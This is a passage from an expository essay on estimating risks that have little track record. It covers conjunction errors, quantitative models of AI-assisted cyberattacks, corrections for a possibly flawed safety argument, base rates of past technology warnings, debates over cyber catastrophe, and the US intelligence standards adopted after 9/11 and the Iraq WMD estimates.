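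A detailed story can push estimates in the opposite direction. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination.

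Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. But the extra detail more than tripled the estimate when it should have lowered it. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people naturally ask how likely the break would be after an invasion, and this higher figure raises their estimate for both events together.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can help people avoid estimating that a narrower group is larger than the group that contains it. When the two psychologists asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did.

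The missing-branch error leads analysts to underestimate risk and the story error leads them to overestimate it, but the two can't be relied on to cancel out. An analyst who writes a vivid account of one attack may overrate that attack and underrate all the attacks nobody has written about. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps helps correct the overrating, because each added step lowers the product, but it doesn't reveal missing routes.

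### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine attack-chain models for cyberattacks, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model estimates the expected annual financial loss by combining the number of attackers, how many attempts they make per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a successful attack.

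The inputs vary a great deal in quality. For attacks with little or no AI, the team used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. For the effect of AI, they had to rely on judgement. Estimators looked at how well AI systems did on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and judged how a given score would change each factor in the model. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover the scenarios at scale, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains how a computer then draws repeatedly from the estimators' ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk.

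In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated a higher expected loss with the AI systems of the time than without them. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. The simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the human experts and gave narrower ranges. Real experts' ranges are often too narrow, so the narrower ranges are no reason to prefer the simulated experts.

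Lewis and colleagues defended the use of personal judgement in such models when it came from people with experience of the step being estimated. They compared it to racetrack betting odds, which closely match race results over the long run. They worried about steps that nobody had experience of. Security specialists know a lot about ordinary ransomware, but they have much less experience of how many more criminals would attack if AI passed a certain test. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them so that experts can find the particular estimates they disagree on, which is a good reason to build such a model even when its total is unreliable.

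### When the argument itself may be wrong

Error bounds usually describe uncertainty within a model and leave out the chance that the whole argument is mistaken. That chance matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has given the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, the full probability is:

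P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, the chance of a serious flaw is 10⁻³, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 10⁻³. The calculation is then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation would barely change it.

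A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives are at stake. The nuclear physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model ignored reactions involving one form of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

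The paper applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York was that it might create a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and one influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. That analysis had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

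RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that its safety case used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed the alternative. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year. If Thomas is right about observers, their correction may itself be wrong, but in either case somebody made a mistake in a high-stakes argument that experts had checked.

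Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would create dangerous black holes. Physicists gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The published analysis gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify an overall probability that low.

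Ord and colleagues then asked how low the risk would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the second term of the formula has to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the safety report.

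One objection is that the same reasoning can inflate any risk. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so a large enough imagined disaster might seem to rule out any action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem as "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

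That works for pencils but not for colliders, where physicists had proposed ways a disaster could happen. For colliders, the estimate depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance. If it is set at 10⁻³, the total risk in the example is one in a million. If it is set at 10⁻⁹, arguing that most flaws in a safety argument don't make the world more dangerous, the total stays at one in a billion. The formula is correct, but someone who wants a frightening total can get one by choosing a high value for this chance.

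It is most useful as a limit on how much reassurance a single calculation can give. To justify a lower estimate of the risk, analysts need further arguments that don't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. This is why the three-layered case for the LHC is stronger than any one of its parts.

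For risks that are not tiny, correcting for a possible flaw in the estimate hardly matters unless the flaw is fairly likely or would change the answer a great deal. The 0.12% estimate for the four-step biological attack barely changes if we assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attack succeeds if there is one. That figure could change far more if the steps depend on each other or if the estimate leaves out other routes.

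## How often past warnings about technology proved true

An analyst who can't break a threat into steps can instead ask how often similar warnings came true in the past. Estimating this base rate doesn't require a theory of how the harm would happen, but it does require a list of past warnings, a judgment of whether each came true, and some reason to think the new warning resembles them. Researchers have made two such lists, mostly of health and environmental scares. One suggests that about four in ten alarms are mistaken. The other suggests that when critics call a warning a false alarm, they are right only about one time in twenty.

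### Thirty-one alarms from 1948 to 1971

In 1977 Edward Lawless published a study of episodes in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. His team picked 45 of more than 200 episodes to examine closely. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur (2004) re-examined 31 of these cases, all from 1948 to 1971, because a generation of further research had settled many of the disputed facts. He judged that 18 of the warnings were valid, meaning that the threat to health was real, and that 13 were mistaken. So 58% of the warnings were valid, though with only 31 cases the 95% range runs from about 40% to 75%.

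Mazur also looked for signs that a newspaper reader could have used at the time to judge a warning. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, warnings more often proved true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to be true when the press was not already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or their sources had worked unusually hard to publicise were just as likely to be valid as those that got routine coverage.

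If hype is equally common among true and false warnings, it isn't evidence for or against a threat. It is therefore a mistake to believe a warning because it gets many headlines or to dismiss it because those headlines are lurid.

The other two marks are only tendencies. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that warned about the insecticide DDT, has neither. Carson had scientific training but was writing as a journalist and citizen, and her readers still remembered the thalidomide disaster and a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries. Yet DDT was seriously harming wildlife.

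The style of argument doesn't distinguish true warnings from false ones either. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons* (Mazur, 1996) compares two mass protests of the 1950s, one on the political left against fallout from nuclear tests and one on the right against fluoride in drinking water. Both objected that the authorities were exposing whole populations, without their consent, to low doses of something dangerous at high doses. Both blamed misguided leaders and worried most about cancer. Mazur found their rhetoric almost interchangeable, yet the case against fallout has held up much better than the case against fluoride at the levels used in tap water. The officials who dismissed the fluoride protesters also lacked good evidence. In 1951 they had little more than crude comparisons of health statistics between towns, and Mazur doubts that regulators would approve fluoridation today on that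 basis.

The chance that any new warning is true may not be 58%, because every case on the list had reached the news. According to a review in *Choice*, quoted by Mazur's publisher, nobody has made a comparable study of warnings that got no hype, went unheeded and later proved true. Some real hazards caused little public alarm. As a child in the 1940s, Mazur had his feet X-rayed in shoe shops, and doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays, a treatment that researchers decades later found to cause thyroid cancer.

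Lawless's team wanted a representative sample but had no firm rules for choosing it. They left out industrial accidents, workplace hazards and almost everything to do with national security, so the list provides very little evidence about threats with an adversary behind them. The cases also date from an era when aircraft sprayed insecticide over neighbourhoods. There were probably more unregulated hazards then than there are now, so a warning had a better chance of being right.

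### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate risks that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this claim by collecting the critics' own examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts and collected 88 cases. Most came from a few books, including one by Mazur.

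In the study, a case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 account of the study, lists the verdict on every case.

| Verdict | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
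| The jury is still out | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | 13% | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power, judged only by the danger of accidents and leaks |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

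Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 US law required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats does not appear to operate in people. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies found harmful effects. It approved no new uses of food irradiation for years, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. A third warning concerned a crop disease rather than a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin the harvest again. The disease returned but did far less damage.

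The fourth case is the swine flu programme of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December because the vaccine appeared to be causing a rare nerve disorder, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By then about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and officials had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

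The officials had relied on a base rate of their own. As far as anyone knew, every new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. But that rule was based on only a handful of epidemics, and in earlier decades a new strain that infected one barracks and died out would probably have gone unnoticed. Their reference class may therefore have included only the strains that had spread. Although the alarm proved false, Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic like the one in 1918 could have killed.

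### What the count of four can support

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence isn't enough to show this, because the 88 cases are complaints about regulation, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in total. This means 4 out of 88 isn't the error rate of precautionary rules. Suppose (the figures are invented) that regulators had made 1,000 such rules and critics had written about 88 of them. The study would be compatible with an error rate of 0.4%, if the other 912 were all justified, or about 30%, if 300 of them were pointless but nobody had written about them.

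The same data support a better argument. People looking for false alarms should have picked the clearest ones, so their lists ought to contain an unusually high share. Only four cases held up as false alarms, and several critics had listed global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer as scares, so their lists are unreliable. That doesn't show that needless rules are rare, since the critics may have chosen their targets for political importance rather than because the science was clear.

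The definition of a false alarm also makes it hard for a case to qualify. A regulated substance that scientists think is 60% likely to be harmless counts as undecided, while there is no matching confidence threshold for calling a risk real. Safety is also difficult to show. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false would bring the total to 15 of 88, or 17%, and adding the 32 undecided cases would bring it to 47, or 53%. Both totals are somewhat too high, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, and some of the undecided risks will prove real. Assessments do change, however. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization and published in 2024 found moderate-certainty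 evidence that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

Some of the verdicts are doubtful in the other direction. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the original study, Cox (2007) praises the idea of counting but objects that the researchers used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks "real". His objection applies to one of the 28 "real" risks, that the amino acid homocysteine causes hardened arteries. Years before the 2013 account appeared, large trials had found that lowering homocysteine with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. According to the discussion of nuclear power, Rasmussen's reactor study ignored human error, but human error was one of its main findings.

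Acid rain is harder to classify. Critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme found in 1996 that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid deposition had damaged sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. Hansen and Tickner therefore correctly count the risk as real, but classifying risks only as "real" or "not real" doesn't show that a prediction of the general death of American forests would have been wrong.

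The two counts also disagree about cases they share. Seven of the 88 entries cite Mazur's book, and Hansen and Tickner accepted none of those seven as a false alarm. They put two of them, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, among the real risks. In Resources for the Future's account of Mazur, the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries was a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner left it undecided. All of them had decades of hindsight and still disagreed, so any base rate depends partly on the opinion of whoever classifies the cases.

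### Collections of missed warnings

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, from 2001, is the opposite kind of collection, with fourteen histories of hazards that include radiation, asbestos and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. In the asbestos chapter, a patient told a British doctor named Murray that nine fellow workers from the same factory were dead. Nobody checked the story or examined the surviving workers, although a factory inspector, Lucy Deane, had proposed collecting the kind of mortality statistics that would have helped. Murray treated the lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there was none. In the terms used earlier for silent records, the exposure was large but the chance that anyone would notice the harm was close to zero.

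These histories are good evidence of how officials miss warnings, but they can't show how often, because the editors chose cases in which officials had missed them. While preparing the first volume, the editors also asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), chose its topics on the advice of its editors, an advisory board and two scientific bodies. In one chapter, Hansen and Tickner write that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". They were comparing alleged false positives that had passed strict screening with failures that editors had picked by hand.

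Missed warnings may be more under-reported than false alarms, but false alarms also have victims who go unnoticed. According to the preface to the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. When a government bans a product, the manufacturer knows what it has lost and has good reason to complain, but a worker who gets cancer thirty years after breathing in dust may never learn the cause. Similarly, if a cautious regulator blocks irradiation that would have killed the bacteria in somebody's chicken, the person who falls ill has no way of knowing that the regulator was partly responsible.

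### Why alarm keeps coming back

Many people who doubt a new warning point to a third group of cases: novels, radio, comic books and television. Each once frightened parents, and those fears now look quaint. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains the repetition as a four-stage cycle.

The cycle begins with *panic creation*. A technology takes up more and more of children's free time, and adults who believe that technology drives social change connect it to what already worries them about the young. In the eighteenth century, people feared that novels were addictive and led to reckless and immoral behaviour. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared the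 way many of them listened to the way an alcoholic drinks.

The second stage is *political outsourcing*. Politicians win attention by taking a stand against the technology, which is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. They then ask scientists to find the answer. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to children's maladjustment. His work helped bring about restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem, which people later blamed on video games and song lyrics.

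The next stage is *wheel reinvention*. Researchers have no shared theory of how media affect people, so they start again with each new device. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. They ask only later which children are harmed, which content harms them, and whether unhappiness leads children to use the technology more, rather than the reverse. By the 1930s and early 1940s, researchers studying film and radio were comparing children by age, sex and temperament, and later researchers went through the same sequence of questions for television and video games.

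In the last stage, *no progress; new panic*, the evidence comes too late to guide policy, and attention shifts to a newer technology. Concern about television, for example, faded as computers and then phones arrived.

Orben explains why concern recurs and why research lags behind it. Her account does not show that any particular concern is false, and she expects some future technologies to be harmful. If a panic follows every technology that becomes popular with children, harmful or not, the panic should not change an analyst's estimate of the harm. A sceptic who treats panic as evidence *against* harm would need to show that harmless technologies cause more panic than harmful ones, and Mazur's result on hype does not support that.

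The way panics end is also a problem for the sceptic's list. According to Orben, people stopped worrying about radio and comics because they moved on to something else, rather than because evidence calmed their fears. Their loss of interest therefore doesn't show that the fears were baseless, though few people would want to reopen the question of radio drama. Nobody has checked every case in a full list of media panics, as Mazur did with his 31 alarms, so there is no figure for the percentage that proved true.

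### The cyber Pearl Harbor

Security warnings have a similar history. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) treats fears about media and fears about computer attacks as two forms of the same thing. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects many later examples. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who claimed he could shut down America with $1 million and 20 people. In 2010 Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagined an attack that wrecked or disrupted all the country's infrastructure in fifteen minutes and killed thousands. In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta spoke of a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

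No catastrophic cyberattack had happened by the end of 2024. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, made the most direct case for scepticism in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020). He counts an attack as a catastrophe only if it has mass effects, including casualties and destruction, and he finds none in 25 years. In his view, most states and all non-state groups lack the skill, criminals see little money in it, and the few governments that could do it fear retaliation. He also reports that one of the first people to warn of such an attack later admitted he had hoped to scare people into action.

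Lawson grants, for the sake of argument, that hackers could knock out a country's infrastructure, and asks whether society would then collapse, as many of the scenarios assume. Air-power theorists predicted the same collapse in the 1920s, arguing that modern industrial states were too interconnected to survive bombing. The Second World War tested this thoroughly. Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war, and mass panic was rare. In Hiroshima, survivors had restored some electric power within a day of the atomic bomb, and the city's banks had begun making payments. The blackout of August 2003 left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, for two days in some places, and New Yorkers directed traffic themselves.

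This is strong evidence against social collapse but not against catastrophe. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in cities that went on functioning. Even the 2003 blackout killed more people than it first appeared to. Lewis writes that nobody died in it, and Lawson cites a report of up to eleven deaths. In 2012 the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared New York City's death records with normal summer levels and estimated about 90 extra deaths. Most of those people died of ordinary diseases, so no one could have identified which deaths the blackout caused.

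Political scientists use the term *threat inflation* for attempts by officials and other elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would support. *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) applies the term to cybersecurity and compares the debate with the months before the Iraq War. In 2002, Bush administration officials anonymously told The New York Times that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper's story on television as support for the claim. The story seemed to confirm the administration's claim independently, but the administration was its source, and the claim was false. Brito and Watkins also object to the often-repeated figure that intruders probe US military computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Probing a network is like trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked, so the figure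 doesn't measure break-ins or damage.

They make a good case for demanding evidence that outsiders can check. They also argue that defence contractors and agencies profit from fear, which is a reason to examine a warning more closely but not to think it false.

While the catastrophe failed to arrive, smaller attacks did real damage:

- Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at destructive speeds and is thought to have ruined about 1,000 of them. When Lawson wrote, Israel's role was still a matter of speculation.
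- In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours.
- NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in June 2017 through a Ukrainian accounting program, spread around the world and wiped the computers of companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the damage at $10 billion.
- In June 2024 a ransomware attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals caused long delays. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that the wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death, so Lewis's 2020 statement that no one had ever died from a cyberattack no longer holds.

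None of these meets Lewis's definition of a catastrophe. But a warning in 1991 that computer attacks would one day destroy machinery, black out homes and cost billions would have been correct. People who used the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" often meant both this modest claim and the extreme claim that attacks would cause a catastrophe.

Lewis himself argues that America's capable adversaries would attempt a catastrophic attack only as part of a major war, and there has been no such war. The lack of such attacks in peacetime is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in wartime. Ukraine is a better test because Russia is a capable attacker and has been fighting a full-scale war there since 2022. Russia has hacked a satellite network and Ukraine's largest mobile operator, but it has done far more damage to the power grid with missiles and drones than with hacking. That supports Lewis,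 although an army with missiles has less need of malware.

The evidence behind the warnings has also changed. Schwartau reasoned from the weakness of the systems, but in January 2024 FBI director Christopher Wray told Congress about intruders whom investigators had found. He said Chinese hackers were positioning themselves inside American infrastructure to "wreak havoc" if China decided to strike.

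### From 58% to zero

Consider an analyst who wants a starting probability for a new warning about a technology. The cases in this section offer at least five.

| Set of past warnings | What counts as coming true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur's 31 public alarms | The threat to health was real | 18 of 31, or 58% |
| Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms | The risk was real | 28 of 88, or 32% |
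| The same list, leaving only the cases they called real or false | The risk was real | 28 of 32, or 88% |
| Warnings of cyber catastrophe, 1991 to 2024 | Mass casualties and destruction | None, or 0% |
| The same warnings | An attack wrecks equipment or costs billions | True by 2017 |

Any new case belongs to many sets at once, and there is no way to calculate which set is the right one. This is called the *reference-class problem*. A person who already has a view can usually find a set that supports it.

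Much of the gap between 58% and zero comes from the third step, deciding what counts as true. Mazur asked whether a hazard existed, while Lewis asked whether a disaster with mass casualties had occurred. The cyber warnings meet Mazur's standard, since the hazard plainly exists. Some of Mazur's 18 valid warnings would probably fail Lewis's standard, because a substance can endanger health without causing a disaster on that scale. Averaging the two figures makes no sense because they measure different things.

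Having no catastrophes so far also doesn't show that the risk is low. If each year from 1991 to 2024 is a trial, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe at about 9% a year. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 23% chance of a first catastrophe in the following ten years. Neither figure accounts for anything known about hackers and their motives, so both are poor forecasts, but they show that 33 years without a catastrophe are too few to rule out a substantial risk.

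The share of warnings that came true also depends on how many times a repeated warning counts, even when the events are the same. Suppose somebody pools Mazur's cases with the predictions of cyber catastrophe. If all those predictions count as one warning, 18 of 32 came true, or 56%. Counting them as one warning a year for 25 years gives 18 of 56, or 32%, and counting them as a hundred separate speeches and articles gives 18 of 131, or 14%. Speakers who borrow from one another aren't independent cases, just as Cheney and The New York Times weren't independent sources on the aluminium tubes.

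To choose cases fairly, the analyst should take warnings from records made at the time, such as old newspapers or parliamentary hearings, because the warnings people remember are mostly the ones that became famous for being right or ridiculous. The records should include little-noticed warnings in technical journals as well as widely publicized ones. The analyst should also set the rules for including a case before looking at how it turned out.

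Each warning needs to be stated as a claim that could prove false, specifying how much harm will occur and by when. "Computer attacks will cause serious harm" is so vague that it could hardly be proved false, unlike "an attack will kill a thousand Americans before 2005". Undecided cases should stay in the table, so that readers can see how much the share of warnings that proved true would change if those cases were resolved either way. A warning that led to effective protection, as the ozone warning did when governments phased out CFCs, needs a separate category.

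The hardest requirement is that the old cases cause harm in the same way as the new one. Mazur's alarms are a poor match for the AI-assisted pathogen, because most were about products that people were already using, while the feared attack needs somebody to attempt it. Predictions about AI-assisted hacking and election fakes involve more similar technology but are very recent. Past attempts at biological attacks are probably the best available comparison. Neither Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax nor the Rajneeshees' salmonella killed anyone, but the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at a US Army laboratory, killed five people. That record suggests that amateurs usually fail and that the main danger is a trained person with access to a good laboratory. Because these attackers had no help from AI, their record can provide a starting estimate of the risk without AI, but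 not of how much a capable model would add.

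## What intelligence standards require when evidence is thin

Intelligence analysts often have to judge threats that nobody has carried out yet, from adversaries who hide what they are doing. The written US rules for this work grew out of two opposite failures. Before 11 September 2001, officials gave too little weight to a kind of attack that had almost no precedent. In 2002, analysts concluded that Iraq had weapons it did not have, partly because they took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

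### An attack that seemed unlikely

Before September 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, quotes a memo that White House adviser Richard Clarke wrote a week before the attacks. Clarke wrote that some in the government saw al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months. That was a fair reading of the track record, but the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning.

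In August 1999, two years before the September 11 attacks, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways al-Qaeda might attack. They judged it unlikely because they assumed that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners also considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea, partly because it seemed unrealistic.

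Nobody at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center worked out how a group would carry out an attack with aircraft. The 9/11 Commission believes that analysts who did so would soon have seen that the terrorists' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to look for. In August 2001, federal agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but nobody connected it to the possibility of such an attack. American agencies had spent decades developing methods to avoid surprise attacks, but the commission found that these methods "were not really tried".

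### Weapons that were not there

In October 2002, US agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They stated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear programme and no substantial stockpiles.

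According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry, analysts started from a reasonable hypothesis that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had repeatedly deceived inspectors. But analysts gradually began to presume the hypothesis was true and to require proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Most agencies wrongly believed that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, but analysts called this a cover story.

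By Bayes' rule, a search that found nothing could only lower the probability that Iraq had weapons or leave it unchanged. Iraq's failure to account for stockpiles it had once declared was better evidence that it had weapons, because a government that had destroyed them would normally be able to prove it. But this evidence was still misleading, since only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons.

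The analysts were also overcorrecting for an earlier mistake. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected, and they came to treat a lack of evidence as suspicious.

The WMD Commission blamed analysts for not telling policymakers how little direct evidence they had, rather than for making inferences with so little. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. Daily briefings made such claims look well supported, because successive reports seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same person.

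### Directive 203

The two failures prompted Congress to write analytic standards into the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. One section, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires regular reviews of finished intelligence reports. Reviewers must check whether analysts describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty, separate intelligence from their own assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate.

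The director's office (ODNI) turned these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it with a new version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. The latest technical amendment, from 2023, requires agency heads to ensure that analysts are trained on the standards every year. The DoD Inspector General (2023) found that new analysts at four military organisations had received no such training during the pandemic. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in 2026, under a notice that all the community's policies are under review.

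The directive sets nine "tradecraft standards" for all intelligence analysis. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to a threat with no track record.

| Standard | In the case of a threat with no track record |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Say whether the evidence is a laboratory test, a company's report or a single informant |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Give a likelihood, a confidence and the reasons for each |
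| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Identify any assumption that fills a gap in the evidence |
| Analyse alternatives | Consider other explanations for the lack of incidents |
| Be relevant and address implications | Say which decisions the judgement affects |
| Argue clearly and logically | Put the main judgement first and include the evidence against it |
| Explain any change from earlier judgements | Say whether new evidence or new reasoning moved the estimate |
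| Make accurate judgements | Commit to how likely the harm is, when it might happen and what form it would take |
| Use visual information where appropriate | Draw the steps of an attack and mark those that somebody has demonstrated |

The standard on accuracy also forbids analysts from avoiding a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong. This matters for new threats because an analyst who writes only that an attack "could" happen will never be wrong, but won't help anybody decide what to do.

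### Words for probabilities

Vague words can mislead the people who have to act on them. In 1961, military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President John F. Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

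Directive 203 prevents this kind of misunderstanding by tying each term to a range of probabilities. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms, and if they mix the sets, they must explain that terms in the same range mean the same thing.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
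| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

On this scale, the Bay of Pigs planners would have had to call success "unlikely".

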